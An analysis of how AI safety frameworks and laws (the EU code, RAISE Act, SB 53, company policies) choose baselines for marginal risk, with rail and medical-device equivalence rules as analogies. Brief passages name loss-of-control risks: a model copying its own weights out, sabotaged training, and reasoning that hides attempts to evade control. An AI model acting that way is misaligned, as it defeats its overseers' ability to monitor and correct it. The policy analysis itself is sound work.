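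The exemption relieves a company of substantial security duties under the code. Without it, signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also encrypt stored weights, control who can reach them, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and test their defences regularly.

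For the risk of theft, the exemption has the same strong justification as Google's option to relax security for models no better than public ones. Stealing twenty exempt models would not give thieves any capability beyond the best open-weight model's, so the exemption is less prone to drift than a rule that accepts a small increase each time.

But besides theft, Commitment 6 also covers measures to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company's systems and to prevent anyone from sabotaging its training. An open-weight model elsewhere reduces neither danger. The developer would still have to keep the risk of losing control acceptable under the rest of the chapter, but it would no longer have specific security duties to help it do so.

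The wording is also vague about what "inferior" means. An open-weight model might be better than the developer's model at programming and mathematics but worse at biology. The similarly safe rule would require a separate comparison for biological risk, but the exemption refers only to "capabilities" and does not require developers to compare each risk separately or add a safety margin. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if the open-weight model were more capable in every dangerous area.

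The exemption partly supports the objection about the laxest developer. Whoever releases the most capable open-weight model determines which other models companies may leave unsecured, even if that release was reckless. The objection applies much less to the "similarly safe" rule, because a reckless rival's model should not qualify as a safe reference model.

### Whether a rival's model can justify weaker filters

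It remains unclear whether a signatory may weaken its safety measures, such as filters and refusals, because a competitor's are weak. Williams and colleagues conclude that Commitment 6 appears to permit comparison with open-weight models for security, but they find it "less clear" whether the same is true for safety.

The chapter's wording gives some support for relaxing safeguards when comparable models are available. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the chapter suggests that they study the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk. Safety measures have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines partly in terms of what is necessary. The chapter also describes biological and cyber risks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and a developer could argue that a rival has already lowered those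 barriers.

The case against is stronger. The drafters wrote an explicit exemption into the security commitment but none into the safety commitment, which suggests they did not intend one there. Signatories have to judge the risks from their own model, and a rival's conduct does not make those risks acceptable. Signatories are also to interpret the chapter's provisions in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On this reading, they can consider a rival's model when estimating risk, but they cannot use it to justify a model that exceeds the limit.

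But this limit is only as strict as the criteria behind it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance and safety, and that providers do not have to disclose that choices such as what "safe" means are decisions they made. A company could therefore include a comparison with competitors in its criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office would see those criteria, because signatories have to describe and justify them in their frameworks, but the chapter does not specify whether the Office should reject them.

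### A small successor and a rival's model

Suppose a developer's largest model has passed the full assessment, and the AI Office has the report. The developer then builds a smaller successor with the same filters. On tests of help with biological weapons, the large model scored 70 and the successor scores 66. Both models score 64 on tests of hacking.

The successor probably counts as similarly safe for both risks, so the developer can release it without outside evaluations of them. But if a change in training has made the successor's written reasoning harder for people to follow, attempts to evade control could be more difficult to notice. The developer then cannot assume that the successor is similarly safe for loss of control, and would still need independent evaluators for that risk.

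The developer then considers a rival's model that is more capable than the successor in every area. The result depends on the rival's safeguards and on whether anyone can download the weights.

| Model used for comparison | Is the successor similarly safe? | Must the developer secure the successor's weights under Commitment 6? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own large model, assessed and not downloadable | Yes, for biological and cyber risk | Yes |
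| The rival's model, assessed, well protected and not downloadable | Probably not, because the developer cannot see enough of it | Yes |
| The rival's model, poorly protected and not downloadable | No, because its risks are probably unacceptable | Yes |
| The rival's model, released in 2026 with open weights and no safeguards | No, because its risks are probably unacceptable | No |

In the last case, the rival's model is too dangerous to be a safe reference model, but it still exempts the successor from the security commitment. The developer must keep its filters unless it can show that the successor's risks would be acceptable without them. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, the rival's poor protection could be the reason for relaxing those filters.

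### Guidance and enforcement in the EU

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

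The AI Office has limited staff to check developers' comparisons. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December, it did not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected any developer's choice of a safe reference model.

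Official guidance has concentrated on parts of the chapter other than the comparison rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, whose work the similarly safe rule can make unnecessary.

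The code's text appears unchanged since July 2025. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, and signatories would be invited to sign any new version. A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has changed the Act itself. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes later start dates for rules on high-risk AI systems and new bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Gao mentions no change to the duties for general-purpose models.

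### Information already available in California and New York

The US state laws make a narrower comparison. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits which sources count in its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

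The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, so a chemistry textbook counts as an existing source but a rival's chatbot does not. If two companies' models both give instructions that no book or website contains, neither company can claim the exclusion by pointing to the other's model.

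California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has a similar exclusion, which the California State Assembly describes as covering model output in substantially the same form as a publicly available source. New York's final law was signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and aligns some key definitions with California's, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two exclusions therefore probably work the same way.

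New York's wording implies that the baseline is the information available in a world without modern AI, so a competitor's new model does not raise it. The baseline still changes as people publish new material, some of which may come from AI. If someone posted a model's dangerous instructions on a website, a developer might argue that the website was now a source other than a foundation model. The Act does not address this case.

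The exclusion is also limited to information, so it does not cover a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if other tools could do the same. It does not clearly cover a model that gathers scattered facts, adapts them to an attacker's equipment and corrects the attacker's mistakes, because no public source offers that help in a similar form.

New York's contribution test can also cover two equally dangerous models that Meta's threshold would miss, because both could materially contribute to the same harm. The existence of a second model does not by itself remove the first from the definition, though a developer may still argue in its defence that someone else was responsible.

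The RAISE Act requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, but it does not specify which safeguards a model needs. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer could include a marginal-risk clause in its framework, but it would risk a penalty if it relaxed safeguards without meeting the clause's conditions. If it later added or materially changed such a clause, it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within thirty days.

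## Choosing the baseline

New York's law excludes AI from the baseline, OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021, and Meta's critical threshold takes every rival model into account. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model needs strong safeguards, even before anyone has tested it.

Suppose again that a new model scores 80 on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons. The developer's framework requires strong safeguards for any model that scores at least 20 points above the baseline. Five baselines appear in developers' policies and in the research on them, and each gives a different result.

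| Baseline | Baseline score | Points the new model adds | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools available in 2021 | 40 | 40 | How much more help can people get than before modern AI? |
| A human expert without AI | 55 | 25 | Could the model replace a skilled adviser? |
| The best open-weight model | 62 | 18 | How much does the model add to help that nobody can withdraw? |
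| The developer's own last model | 74 | 6 | What has changed since the last assessment? |
| A competitor's closed model | 78 | 2 | How much would a blocked user lose by switching? |

The model crosses the threshold if the developer compares it with the tools of 2021 or with a human expert, but not if the developer compares it with any existing AI model.

### What each baseline hides

**Human performance.** Researchers can compare a model with people by giving both the same questions, or by running a trial in which some people use the model and others don't. On a virology test called VCT, the best models score around 52%, against an expert baseline of about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should focus on how much a model increases a user's ability to do harm, which only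 a trial with people can show directly. A model might beat virologists on written questions and still fail to get a novice through the laboratory work. A rule based only on whether a model outperforms experts also makes no distinction between a score of 52% and one of 90%.

**The tools of a fixed year.** Measuring every model against the tools available in a fixed year gives them all the same starting point, so readers can compare results from 2024 and 2026. But this baseline ignores what attackers can get elsewhere today, so it can't show whether a safeguard still prevents anything. It also doesn't establish that the original risk was tolerable. *Responsible Scaling*, an early comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, noted that a tentative Anthropic threshold required the risk of AI misuse to be roughly equal to the risk of misuse without AI. If the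 two risks add up, that threshold would let AI roughly double the total.

A fixed baseline can also include AI. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models trail the most advanced ones, suggests a baseline of early 2024. A developer may treat a model as safe if it meets certain conditions, including scoring substantially lower than both the frontier models of that time and human experts on tests of dangerous capabilities.

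The easiest baseline for a developer to use is its own previous model, because it has full access to both models and can run the same tests on each. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general case for comparing a new system with the one it replaces. An assessor may be able to tell whether the replacement is worse even when evidence of how safe either system is arrives too late, costs too much or is incomplete. The argument assumes that the old system is withdrawn. If a developer keeps selling its old model alongside the new one, the risks of the two may add up.

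Comparing a new model with the last one also hides how much a developer's models have improved in total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that in Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82 relative to people without the model, and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Opus 4.5's multiplier was only about 8% higher than Opus 4's, but it fell just short of the 2× threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. Another 8% increase would have crossed the threshold, though Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

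The **best open-weight model** is a baseline that rarely falls, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can also repeat the developer's tests on it. But the comparison doesn't account for the effort of using such a model. Someone who can type a question into a popular chatbot might not have the hardware or skill to run a large open-weight model.

**A competitor's closed model.** This baseline is the most directly relevant to substitution, in which a user blocked by one model switches to another that will do the same task. But the competitor's raw score can overstate the help that attackers actually get. If its filters limit that help to 45 points, a new model without filters would add 35 points, not the two shown in the table. The baseline would also fall if the competitor later improved its filters or withdrew its model.

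### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two types of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by including only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The two types correspond roughly to fixed and moving baselines, although a baseline can include AI and still be fixed, as in METR's template.

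Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which type of baseline they use. This matters because, as Alaga and Chen warn, a shift towards post-AI baselines can lead to drift. A reader who doesn't know the baseline cannot tell whether "little added risk" means little compared with 2023 or with last month.

The inconsistency can occur within a single company. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological risk, an undated one for cyberattacks, and a 2024 one for AI self-improvement. A model counts as High for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as a very capable engineering assistant would, relative to their 2024 baseline. One test for the Critical level is whether a model causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In its separate governance framework, OpenAI compares models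 in the lowest biological tier with "publicly available information or search engines", also without a date. Many search engines now answer questions with AI, so the baseline for that tier may already have changed.

Companies also use different baselines. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' frameworks in June 2025, Anthropic, unlike Microsoft and Meta, used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question that would benefit from a common approach.

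Developers still had no shared baseline in 2026, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which warns that comparison with competitors may foster a false sense of safety. One open problem it lists is how developers can measure risk so that results stay comparable but also reflect risk building up across the industry. It classifies this problem as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus. If that is right, developers can agree on a baseline date and publish results against it without waiting for new research.

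Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, write that most frameworks compare new models with existing AI instead of with people or non-AI tools, a practice that could gradually normalize intolerable risks. "Most" may be too strong, since Google DeepMind compares misuse risk with a world without generative AI and several other developers name no baseline. They also complain about undefined terms, which is harder to dispute because a threshold of "sufficient uplift" means little unless the developer states the baseline for measuring it.

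Even a threshold with a precise number needs a stated baseline. Jackson and colleagues report that the developer Magic sets one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. If three successive models each cut that cost to a third of its previous level, it falls to one twenty-seventh of the original, even though no single model made a tenfold cut. The threshold doesn't specify which year's costs to use as the baseline, so whether the third model crosses it depends on the year Magic chooses.

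The tools available to attackers can change a lot within a year. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organizations and extort them in a month. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A developer that compared its model with "existing tools" would have had a much more dangerous baseline at the end of 2025 than at the start.

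Alaga and Chen make three recommendations to developers:

1. State whether the baseline is pre-AI or post-AI. This costs almost nothing and would let readers interpret the results that developers already publish.

2. Be more transparent about the factors that contribute to risk. A developer might, for example, disclose how many people can use a model and how often its filters fail.

3. Prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This is the hardest of the three, because no company controls the total. It also requires someone to measure the total, and comparing each new model with the last one does not do that.

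### The arithmetic of baseline drift

The Frontier Model Forum calls baseline drift "risk creep". It warns that small increases in risk compound, and that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises total risk by no more than 10% of the level the previous release left behind. If every release uses the full allowance, total risk after *n* releases is:

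total risk = original risk × 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Total risk (original = 1) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 1.21 | 10% | 21% |
| 4th | 1.46 | 10% | 46% |
| 5th | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
| 7th | 1.95 | 10% | 95% |
| 8th | 2.14 | 10% | 114% |
| 10th | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |

After ten releases, total risk is about 2.6 times the original, even though every developer has followed the rule. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people would rise from 10% to about 26%, and expected deaths would rise from 1,000 a year to nearly 2,600.

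A fixed baseline would stop the same series of releases, at a point that depends on the limit. If total risk may never exceed the original by more than 10%, the first release reaches the limit and the second exceeds it. A limit of 50% above the original stops the fifth release, and a limit of double the original stops the eighth. A fixed baseline doesn't determine which limit is right, but a moving baseline places no limit on total risk.

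Allowing a smaller increase per release only delays the growth in risk. If each release may add 2% to the existing risk, the total more than doubles by the 36th release. Ten developers that each released four models a year would reach that point in eleven months. Risk also grows more slowly if the allowance is a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack starts at 10%. If each release may add one percentage point, ten releases raise it to 20%, compared with 26% if each release may increase it by 10% of its current level.

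These figures show what the rule permits and are not a forecast. They assume that each release uses its full allowance, that new models add to the risk from old ones, and that defences don't improve. If better vaccines or software repairs removed about 9% of the risk between releases, the total would stay level. Rail and medical-device regulators have decades of experience with similar comparison rules. Risk could also drift upward without such a rule if developers' tests were too imprecise to detect a 10% change.

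Under a post-AI baseline, a dangerous model can also look safer because the world has become more dangerous. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a hostile forum post, describes a laboratory doing risky virus research with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, or about 11% a year. Suppose nine equally careless laboratories already exist and their accidents are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a pandemic within the year is about 66%, and a tenth laboratory raises it to about 70%. The tenth is as careless as the others, but it adds only about four percentage points because a pandemic was already likely without it.

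### The case against a fixed baseline

The problems with a fixed baseline grow over time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change over the years, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, cheaper laboratory equipment could make an attack easier, and a new vaccine could make it less deadly. Once every competitive model far exceeds the tools of 2021, a threshold based on those tools no longer helps a developer or regulator decide which models deserve the most attention. Fair trials also become harder to run, because the comparison group has to work without tools its members use every day.

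A fixed baseline can also require safeguards that no longer prevent anything. In the table of five baselines, a model that scored 60 would be 20 points above the tools of 2021, so the developer would have to apply strong safeguards. But anyone could download an open-weight model that scores 62. An attacker able to run that model could use it whenever the developer's filters refused a request, while legitimate biologists would still face those refusals.

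The Forum represents companies that would pay for such safeguards, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If a filter stops nobody, the developer could do more good by spending the money on something else. That conclusion applies only to the one safeguard and doesn't make the total risk acceptable. A company that drops the filter still has no reason to stop measuring its models against a fixed-date baseline.

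A fixed baseline is therefore better for capability thresholds and for tracking total risk, because both need a starting point that does not change. If the baseline year becomes too remote, a developer can move it openly and publish results against both the old and new dates for a while, much as statisticians do when they update the base year of a price index.

A moving baseline is defensible for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a particular safeguard still prevents harm. Williams and colleagues note that similar reasoning occasionally appears in research on viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, assessors may consider the added risk from another one relatively low, whereas a new pathogen would bring new risks. But unlike frontier AI developers, those laboratories operate under strict regulation. Unless a regulator or someone else tracks the total risk, a developer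 that relies on a moving baseline cannot tell when many small increases have added up to a large one.

Among the moving baselines, the best open-weight model is usually the safest choice, because outsiders can check the comparison and nobody can withdraw the model. Using a competitor's closed model requires much stronger evidence. The developer's own last model is reasonable for screening minor updates if the developer also regularly compares new models with a fixed reference point. Human performance is most useful as a baseline when no earlier tool could do the task.

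None of these baselines works well for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that this risk has no baseline without AI. The developer therefore has to judge whether the absolute level of risk is acceptable.

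## What equivalence rules in rail and medical devices show

Arithmetic can show that baseline drift is possible, but not whether it happens under real regulators. Rail and medical devices offer some evidence, because regulators in both industries accept new products by comparing them with existing ones. French rail rules put so many conditions on the comparison that risk should hold steady or fall. The main US route for medical devices has fewer conditions, and it allowed the sale of a hip implant whose chain of comparisons led back to designs that had left the market because they failed too often.

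### Rail systems "globally at least as good"

The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Its current form, GAME, replaces "as good" with "equivalent". A May 2003 decree made GAME compulsory for urban systems such as trams and metros, according to STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) and an earlier edition of that guide. STRMTG is the French state's technical service for these systems.

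"Globally" means that the builder must justify the safety of the whole system, because parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. The builder can offset a weakness in one part with a stronger part elsewhere or with an operating measure such as extra maintenance. But STRMTG does not let a lower risk of hitting pedestrians make up for a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires, which could kill many people at once.

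The guide also rules out an argument that resembles the case for marginal-risk clauses. Suppose similar tramways cause one death a year, and a new one would cause three but replace car journeys that cause five. Building it would prevent two deaths a year overall. The builder cannot use that reduction to justify a less safe tramway, because STRMTG believes this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. If the city then abandons the tramway and its residents keep driving, more people die than if it had been built. Perhaps more often, the builder can afford to make the tramway safer.

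Comparison with an existing system is only one way to satisfy the rule. Binding technical regulations come first, followed by recognized engineering standards. If no relevant standard exists, the builder may use a reference system, which must meet several conditions:

- It has run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that exposed a safety fault.
- It does a comparable job in comparable conditions, so a metro needs a metro as its reference.
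- State inspectors accept it as a reference.

The builder must then identify every difference between the two systems and deal with any gap between the older system's standards and current ones. STRMTG prefers a recently opened reference system and states that equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new system.

These conditions explain why, in principle, the rule can hold risk steady or lower it. If standards stay the same, each new tramway must match one with a good record. If standards improve, the new tramway must take account of the improvement, and it may later become the reference for another, which would have to match the higher standard. The guide describes this procedure but gives no accident statistics, so it doesn't show whether risk falls in practice. The rule applies to each system separately, so total risk can still rise as systems are added. A country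 with ten equally safe tramways will have more accidents than a country with one.

EU rail rules offer a similar choice of methods. *The Safety Validators* describes three: following codes of practice, comparing with a similar reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. For a significant change, an assessment body must validate the evidence. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the French approach beyond rail, to automated road transport.

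A regulator could instead set an absolute limit on individual risk, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year for a regular passenger. If existing railways have a risk of 1 in a million, this limit would let a new one be ten times as dangerous, but an equivalence rule would not. If existing railways have a risk of 1 in 10,000, the limit would block a new one that was no more dangerous than they are, while a simple equivalence rule would allow it. The limit therefore protects people better than equivalence only when existing products are riskier than the limit allows.

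*Is it safe enough* (van Veen, 2017) calls drafting valid criteria for acceptable rail risk "a daunting task", but regulators sometimes have to set them. When a design is so new that it has no reference system or applicable standard, the French guide requires an explicit risk analysis against a safety objective fixed in advance.

### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began reviewing most medical devices before sale only after a 1976 law. Under that law, high-risk devices were meant to go through premarket approval, in which the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices go through an easier process, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already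 legally on the market.

The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or be as safe and effective as the predicate without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness.

At first, the predicate had to be a device from before the 1976 law, so the baseline was fixed. In 1990 Congress also allowed comparison with devices cleared since then. Device C could now rely on device B, which had relied on device A, even if C and A had little in common. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for this cycle, in which repeated clearances change a technology in small steps.

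The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), found that about a third of devices entering the market came through 510(k) and only 1% through premarket approval, while most of the rest needed no review. It concluded that 510(k), with some exceptions, was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not be made to do so while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

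After 1976, expert panels sorted types of device into risk classes, but neither they nor the FDA assessed the clinical safety of the individual devices that served as the oldest predicates. Many later devices were therefore equivalent to devices that nobody had evaluated. The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the equivalence route with one that gives reasonable assurance of safety throughout a device's life.

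The committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it thought long clinical use gave some confidence in older devices. This is only limited reassurance, because the committee also found the data on devices already in use too poor to be a useful guide to their safety.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, shows how a chain of comparisons can fail. Implants of this type were high-risk devices, but the FDA had not finished moving all such devices to premarket approval. It cleared the ASR XL through 510(k) in 2008, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial.

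The implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head had each appeared in earlier devices, but its head was larger than theirs and no earlier device had combined all three features. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced 95 devices in its ancestry, going back to three hip implants from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash. All three had disappeared from the market long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other implants.

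Repair surgery was often at least four times as common among patients with metal-on-metal hips as among those with traditional implants, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). Australia's joint registry, which records how implants perform, showed a higher rate of repeat surgery for DePuy's ASR, a metal-on-metal hip, after nine months. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after the Australian registry and its counterpart for England and Wales reported unexpectedly high early failure rates, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*.

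The three old hips remained eligible as predicates because the law disqualifies a device only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it misbranded or adulterated. If a maker voluntarily withdraws a failing product, it can still serve as a predicate. RAPS reports that Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency was legally required to accept such predicates.

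Other devices have similar histories. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* mapped 2,118 hip devices from 1976 to 2020. Of the 51 that reached the market in the year to May 2020, 32 had a direct or indirect link to a predicate recalled for a design fault. Some of those links may be remote, since a single device could have as many as 242 descendants. A descendant also may not share the fault. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants and found no public clinical data for any.

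### Whether recalled predicates lead to more recalls

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) tested whether problems pass from predicates to the devices cleared as equivalent to them. It started with 156 devices that were cleared through 510(k) and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious type of recall, for faults with a high probability of serious harm or death. Researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate with its own Class I recall.

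The 44% figure is hard to interpret alone because every device in that group had been recalled, so the study also compared devices that relied on recalled predicates with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 11.4. The predicates may not have caused all the extra recalls, because matching may have missed other differences, such as poor quality control at some makers. Still, an association this large suggests that a predicate's recalls should count against it.

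Even so, serious recalls are rare. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, puts the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for 510(k) devices and 5.8% for devices with premarket approval. For recalls of any kind, the figures are 12.6% and 32.0%. These figures do not show that the 510(k) route is safer, because the most dangerous devices go through premarket approval. But they are evidence against the idea that most 510(k) devices are defective, or that a full review prevents recalls.

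### The FDA's unfinished reforms

In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices cleared based on older predicates, starting with predicates more than ten years old. It dropped the focus on age after public comment. An old implant may have years of evidence behind it, but for software a recent predicate may be better because it has modern security features.

The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft, instead recommends choosing a predicate that:

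1. went through well-established tests;
2. still performs safely in use;
3. has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use;
4. has had no design-related recall.

If no such predicate exists, the maker should explain how the new device addresses the old one's faults. These recommendations would have weighed heavily against using the hips that served as predicates for the ASR XL, but they are not binding and do not change which predicates are legally eligible. The FDA has also created an alternative route that relies on agreed performance standards instead of direct comparison with a predicate, according to Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*.

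Three years later, the draft had made little visible progress. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction", along with related drafts on implants and clinical data. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* that the device maker Abbott and the trade group AdvaMed asked the agency to withdraw all three, arguing that they are burdensome and go beyond existing law. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots. The predicate guidance does not appear to have been finalized.

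### What separates the two rules

Four differences help to explain why the French rule resists drift better than 510(k). The table adds OpenAI's marginal-risk clause for comparison.

| | French rail rule | US 510(k) route | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reference known to be safe? | Yes, from at least two years of good experience | Often not | No, the rival must lack comparable safeguards |
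| Can it be disqualified later? | Yes, if experience exposes a safety fault | Only by FDA removal or a court finding | No rule requires OpenAI to restore safeguards if the rival changes |
| Who judges the comparison? | State inspectors, with independent assessors for major projects | The FDA, using a predicate the maker proposes | OpenAI |
| Which existing product counts? | Preferably a recent one with a good record | Any eligible predicate, even a poor one | A poorly protected rival |

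The most important difference is whether the reference has to be safe. French rail rules don't accept a system with a poor safety record as a reference, whereas a rival's model qualifies under OpenAI's clause because it is poorly protected. The EU code's rule on safe reference models is closer to the French approach, because it requires the reference model's risks to be acceptable and lets a model lose its reference status.

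Independent review helps, but the hip implant case shows that it is not enough. The FDA is independent of device makers, yet it still had to accept predicates it might have preferred to reject. A reviewer of AI developers' comparisons would likewise need the power to reject the model a developer had chosen for comparison.

The effect of an equivalence rule also depends on whether a maker has to match the best product or only the worst. Suppose all implants sell equally well, and the three on the market fail in 2%, 4% and 8% of patients, an average of 4.7%. If five new makers each add an implant that matches the worst one, the average failure rate rises to 6.75%, even though no new implant is less safe than the worst one already on sale.

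Workload may explain part of the contrast between rail and medical devices, since the FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k), far more than the number of new tramways any inspector has to examine. But it doesn't explain all of it, because the hip implant's history follows directly from the rules on predicates.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

A bad hip implant harms the patient who receives it. If the FDA refuses to clear it, surgeons can use a better one, so the refusal prevents harm. A model's misuse filters mainly protect other people from the user, who may switch to another model when blocked. The 510(k) record therefore doesn't refute the argument that some AI safeguards no longer prevent anything, but it shows why a developer should have to prove that claim instead of merely pointing to an equally dangerous product.

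Evidence also accumulates faster for implants and trams than for AI models. Thousands of patients with the same hip implant gave the Australian registry a clear signal within months. Two years without a disaster would reveal much less about an AI model. A model that created a 10% chance of catastrophe each year would still have an 81% chance of getting through two years without one. A very dangerous model could therefore qualify as a reference under a French-style requirement for a good operating record, and many models would be obsolete before they had completed the two years.

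Attackers make the comparison harder still because, unlike the physical wear on a hip implant, they can seek out the weakest product. A criminal can try several models and use whichever has the weakest filters. Two models with the same average refusal rate may therefore pose different risks if one has a loophole that attackers can find and share.

The 510(k) route also depends on a device's intended use, which is much narrower for a hip implant than for a general-purpose model that can write software, explain virology and operate a computer. Generative AI is already challenging the FDA's approach within medicine. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It is seeking views on a "competency-based" approach, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework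 for regulating GenAI devices*.

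## Checking that the other model is as capable and less protected

Before a developer relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's model, it has to establish that the rival's model has reached the same dangerous capability and has weaker safeguards. If either is false, the argument for relaxing safeguards fails. Even if both are true, harm might still rise.

### Why a developer can overrate a rival

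Developers struggle to judge how capable even their own models are. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stronger standard of protection than it had used for any earlier model. It said this was a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed that standard. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction.

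Anthropic held the weights and knew how it had trained the model. A competitor that declared Opus 4 to be past the threshold would have been claiming to know more about the model than Anthropic did. (Opus 4's strong safeguards would have ruled it out as a reason for relaxing anyway.)

With less access, a competitor may have to rely on what the rival has published. Williams and colleagues warn that model cards, research papers and press releases may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that are not comparable. By DeepSeek's own figures, its open-weight model V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. But when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

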